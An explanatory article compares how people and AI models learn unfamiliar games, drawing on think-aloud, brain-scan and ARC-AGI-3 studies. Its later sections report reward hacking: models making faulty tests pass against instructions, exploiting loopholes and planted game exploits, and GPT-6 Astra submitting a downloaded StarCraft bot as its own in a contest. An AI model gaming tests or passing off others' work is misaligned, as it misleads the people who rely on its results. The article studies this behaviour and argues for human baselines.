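A log of actions rarely shows why a player took them. A player who pushes the same block against a wall five times in a puzzle game may be testing whether the wall breaks, carrying out a plan that needs five pushes, or acting on a false belief that the block will open a door. The recordings that ARC Prize released for its public games don't include players' reasons for their actions.

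*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's speech as well as their actions. Its dataset, from October 2026, contains 144 completed plays of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions matched in time to what the players were saying. It also includes 250 publicly released runs by language models on the same games for comparison.

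### Thinking aloud

The players came from Prolific, a website for paid research studies. They first had ten minutes to win a practice game while talking, and only those who won continued. The researchers then assigned each person three games, with up to an hour for each. After about ten seconds of silence, an on-screen message reminded the player to keep talking. The researchers instructed players to prioritise detailed commentary over speed, so the action counts are not a good human baseline for efficiency.

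Most of the comparisons use 119 successful model runs with three harnesses. VISTA stores images of past situations for the model to look up, Schema builds a program that simulates the game, and OPINE-World tests hypotheses and checks them against replays.

To find out when players understood a game, two of the researchers studied the source code and listed 354 rules, such as "clicking a green support removes it". For each play-through, they wanted to know when each rule first took effect (the *trigger*) and when the player first understood it (*recognition*). Code inserted into the games detected the triggers. In the five-by-five grid game, a player triggers the key rule by stepping on the key, perhaps by accident. The player might recognize the rule several moves later, when the door opens. Recognition might also come before the player touches the key, if they say they will need it for the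 door.

The OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol used the transcripts and actions to mark when players recognised a rule. It accepted as evidence a correct statement of the rule, or a deliberate test or prediction whose outcome ruled out other explanations. It did not count triggering a rule by accident or finishing a level. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements and found 97 correct.

By this standard, people recognised 78% of the rules they could have observed. This figure depends as much on the records as on the players, because a player can understand a rule without leaving any sign of it. GPT-6 Astra finished all 25 games with the Provider Adapter, but its public records show signs of recognition for only 41% of the rules. With the Standard harness, it finished only 12 games, but its records show signs of recognition for 78%.

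### Rough ideas and exact numbers

People often described a rule without its details. One player of *tu93* noticed that an enemy followed their path and planned to lead it on a detour, but didn't work out how far behind it would be. Liu and colleagues found such *qualitative descriptions* in 50.0% of the human play-throughs and 14.3% of the successful model runs. Models also recorded exact values, such as a downward movement of six pixels.

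Some of this difference may come from how each group expressed itself, because casual speech is imprecise, while a program that simulates a game needs exact numbers. A player who says that an enemy "follows me" may know more about its timing than they mention.

The researchers also classified each stretch of play by its purpose. The table covers the stretches in which the player was trying to learn something.

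| Reason for seeking information | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Investigating an unexpected result | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| More than one of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |
| Unclear | 0.3% | – |

People seem much more willing than models to click on something just to see what happens, but the size of the gap depends on what the mixed cases contain. Over a third of the models' information-seeking was classed as mixed. If all of it included some exploration without a hypothesis, the models' total for such exploration would be 46.2%, higher than the human figure.

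People and models struck a similar balance between pursuing a goal and gathering information. Liu and colleagues' three main categories (pursuing a goal, gathering information, or both) cover about 85% of human actions and nearly all model actions. Of the human actions that fit a category, 56% pursued a goal, 11% gathered information and 34% did both, compared with 57%, 12% and 31% for the models.

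Mistaken beliefs were far more common in the model records. Liu and colleagues counted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules in 119 model runs, compared with 15 in 144 human play-throughs. Both groups later corrected about three quarters of their errors. The researchers suggest that the models' errors are easier to find because beliefs are explicit in their notes and code. People more often said that they did not understand a rule at all (79 times, compared with 29 for the models).

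### Who is missing from the think-aloud data

The human data include only completed games. The 64 players could have contributed 192 play-throughs at three games each, but Liu and colleagues do not report how many they abandoned. Excluding unfinished games matters most for the count of wrong conclusions, because a player who holds on to a false belief is more likely to give up. In ARC Prize's own recordings of the same games, only 42% of plays ended in a win.

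Talking may also change how people play. A player who has to explain a vague hunch may turn it into a hypothesis and test it, or may play more slowly and carefully. Liu and colleagues had no silent group for comparison. ARC Prize's recordings could partly serve as one, although those players had less time and earned a bonus for each game they finished.

A further weakness is that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled both groups, including runs in which it was the player. It may label its own style of reasoning more accurately than a person's half-finished sentences. The researchers reviewed the labels that describe the purpose of actions, and report that all 30 in an independent check were correct. But with no errors in a sample of 30, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

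### Reasoning models and brain scans

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models without asking the players to speak. It used an existing dataset of 32 adults who had learned simple video games inside a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. Objects appeared as coloured squares with abstract symbols, so players had to discover which was a key, a box or an enemy.

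Eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, which write out a chain of thought before they act, played the same games. They received the grid as text, with colours in place of object names, and could reread their earlier reasoning. Botos and colleagues also tested two reinforcement learning agents: DDQN, a refinement of DQN, and EfficientZero, which plans with a learned model of the game. They also tested EMPA, a program that starts with a list of all the possible types of rule and works out which ones apply.

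The main behavioural measure was the number of steps a player took to first win a level. Botos and colleagues calculated the distance between each agent's distribution of step counts and the human distribution on a logarithmic scale. An agent that always needed twice as many steps as people would be log 2 away, whether it took 40 steps instead of 20 or 4,000 instead of 2,000.

| Player | Distance from human step counts | Median steps per later win | Levels solved |
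|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 | 75% |
| Eight reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 | 11% to 65% |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 | 64% |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 189 | 28% |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 | – |

The reasoning models were much closer to people than the reinforcement learning agents were, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was the closest. But steps to the first win can be counted only on levels the player wins, so a model can resemble people on this measure and still fail most levels. The smallest model solved only 12 of the 108 levels.

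People and models also played under different conditions. People moved to the next level after 60 seconds whatever happened, while the models had to win twice in a row. Botos and colleagues cut the human records to imitate the two-win rule. The models' prompt also described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. According to the appendix, the analyses cover only four games, but the totals in the main text match the full set.

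People and models played less alike once they had won a level. People usually needed far fewer steps the next time, but some models repeated their first winning route exactly, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all.

For the brain comparison, Botos and colleagues gave the models the game states that each participant had seen, rather than having the models play, and used the models' internal activity to predict that participant's brain signals. They fitted the predictions on two thirds of the levels and tested them on the rest. Separate variables accounted for button presses, the particular game and level, and the passage of time.

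In the visual areas of the brain, the strongest reasoning models' predictions correlated with the measured signals at about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the best reinforcement learning agent. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation, but brain scans are noisy, and the researchers could not easily estimate the best possible result because no two games unfolded in the same way. An untrained network with the same design did more than six times worse, which shows that training mattered.

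Removing the hints from the prompt or 90% of the game history hardly changed the predictions. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match is in how a model represents the current situation, so these results do not show that the models learn or plan as people do. The model that best predicted brain activity was also not the one that played most like people.

### What people know before they start

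People learn new games quickly partly because of what they already know. Pedro Tsividis and co-authors reported in 2017 that people can learn Atari games within minutes, far faster than DQN. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and co-authors tested how much prior knowledge contributes by changing the appearance of a simple video game. When they hid some familiar visual cues, the time people needed to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than 20. General expectations, for example that distinct objects matter and that similar-looking things behave alike, were especially important.

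ARC-AGI-3 and the games in the scanner study reduce the advantage of prior knowledge by leaving out familiar pictures, but can't remove it. Players in the scanner still solved three quarters of the levels. In the think-aloud study, people drew analogies with things outside the game in 26% of play-throughs. One player thought an object in *bp35* might be a teleport pipe like those in *Super Mario*, then rejected the idea when the game didn't respond as expected.

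Language models bring prior knowledge too. Liu and colleagues found outside analogies in 22% of the successful model runs, including one that compared the game *lf52* to peg solitaire. People recognised 4% of the rules before they had taken effect, and models recognised 7% to 11% across the three harnesses. A model might do this because it saw something similar in training, but it could also infer the rule from the opening screen or an earlier level.

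### Rule-breaking without a human baseline

Researchers also use games and artificial tasks to test whether models break rules or exploit faulty rewards. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct solutions failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests and offered the honest alternative of writing "ABORT" and explaining the problem. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that input.

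Models differ greatly in how often they cheat when a test contradicts the task. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and reported the faulty test in 238 of them. The other three models cheated in 264 of 360 attempts. In 72 of those, they clearly explained to the user that the test contradicted the task.

These numbers are hard to judge without knowing what people would do. Some programmers would report the faulty test, and others might quietly make it pass to get the job done. A short search of the literature found no study that put people into these test environments.

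*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) comes closest to comparing people and models on the same task. Some models exploited a vague request by giving away only one object, whatever their budget. The paper contrasts this with people, who might be expected to comply more readily when little is at stake. However, it bases that expectation on earlier research into how people use loopholes, not on people doing the same task.

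A human baseline would help separate a model's willingness to cheat from the effects of a badly written task. *CheatBench* (2026) describes a chess test in which the original prompt asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when the researchers instead asked the agents to demonstrate their chess ability with other players. Some people might also read the original wording as permission to use any means. If human players cheated as often as the models under both prompts, the wording would explain much of the behaviour, but if they cheated under neither, the explanation would have to lie with the models.

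Recordings of people would be just as useful in games with planted exploits. The models in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) often played several games before discovering the exploit, and were more likely to use it again after the first time. This could mean that success encourages further cheating, or only that a model has to find an exploit before it can use it. Human players would also have to judge whether an unexpected shortcut is a bug or part of the game. An action log would show only that they took the shortcut, but a think-aloud recording could show which they believed it was.

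Asking people in a survey whether they would cheat may not be enough. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the models' stated willingness to take shortcuts correlated only weakly (0.30) with how often they cheated. The estimate is very uncertain because it covers only five models and the questions concerned different tasks, but it is a reason to measure what people do.

### The copied StarCraft bot

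StarSkirmish is a fan-made contest in which language models each have an hour to write a bot that plays the 1998 strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra's bot kept losing to bots written by people. Astra then downloaded Stardust, a highly rated bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created in 2020, and used it in place of its own.

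The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue. Within hours, he said it could now beat top bots. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) reports that two days later he asked whether Astra could avoid a 0–1000 record, then answered that it could not. Neither report reconciles the two statements.

We know only that Astra lost repeatedly and then downloaded Stardust. The headline adds that it decided to cheat out of frustration. Neither article mentions a rule against using other people's code. Programmers often reuse published code, so Astra may have considered Stardust a legitimate resource. Or it may have understood that the contest was meant to test its own work and ignored this.

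To compare Astra with people, the organiser could give a group of programmers the same instructions, internet access and hour of working time, and let them lose to the same opponents. If many of them also submitted Stardust, the instructions would probably be the problem. If nearly all of them kept working on their own bots or asked whether copying was allowed, Astra's behaviour would look more unusual. Astra would also have to repeat the task many times, because a single incident does not show how often it would submit Stardust.
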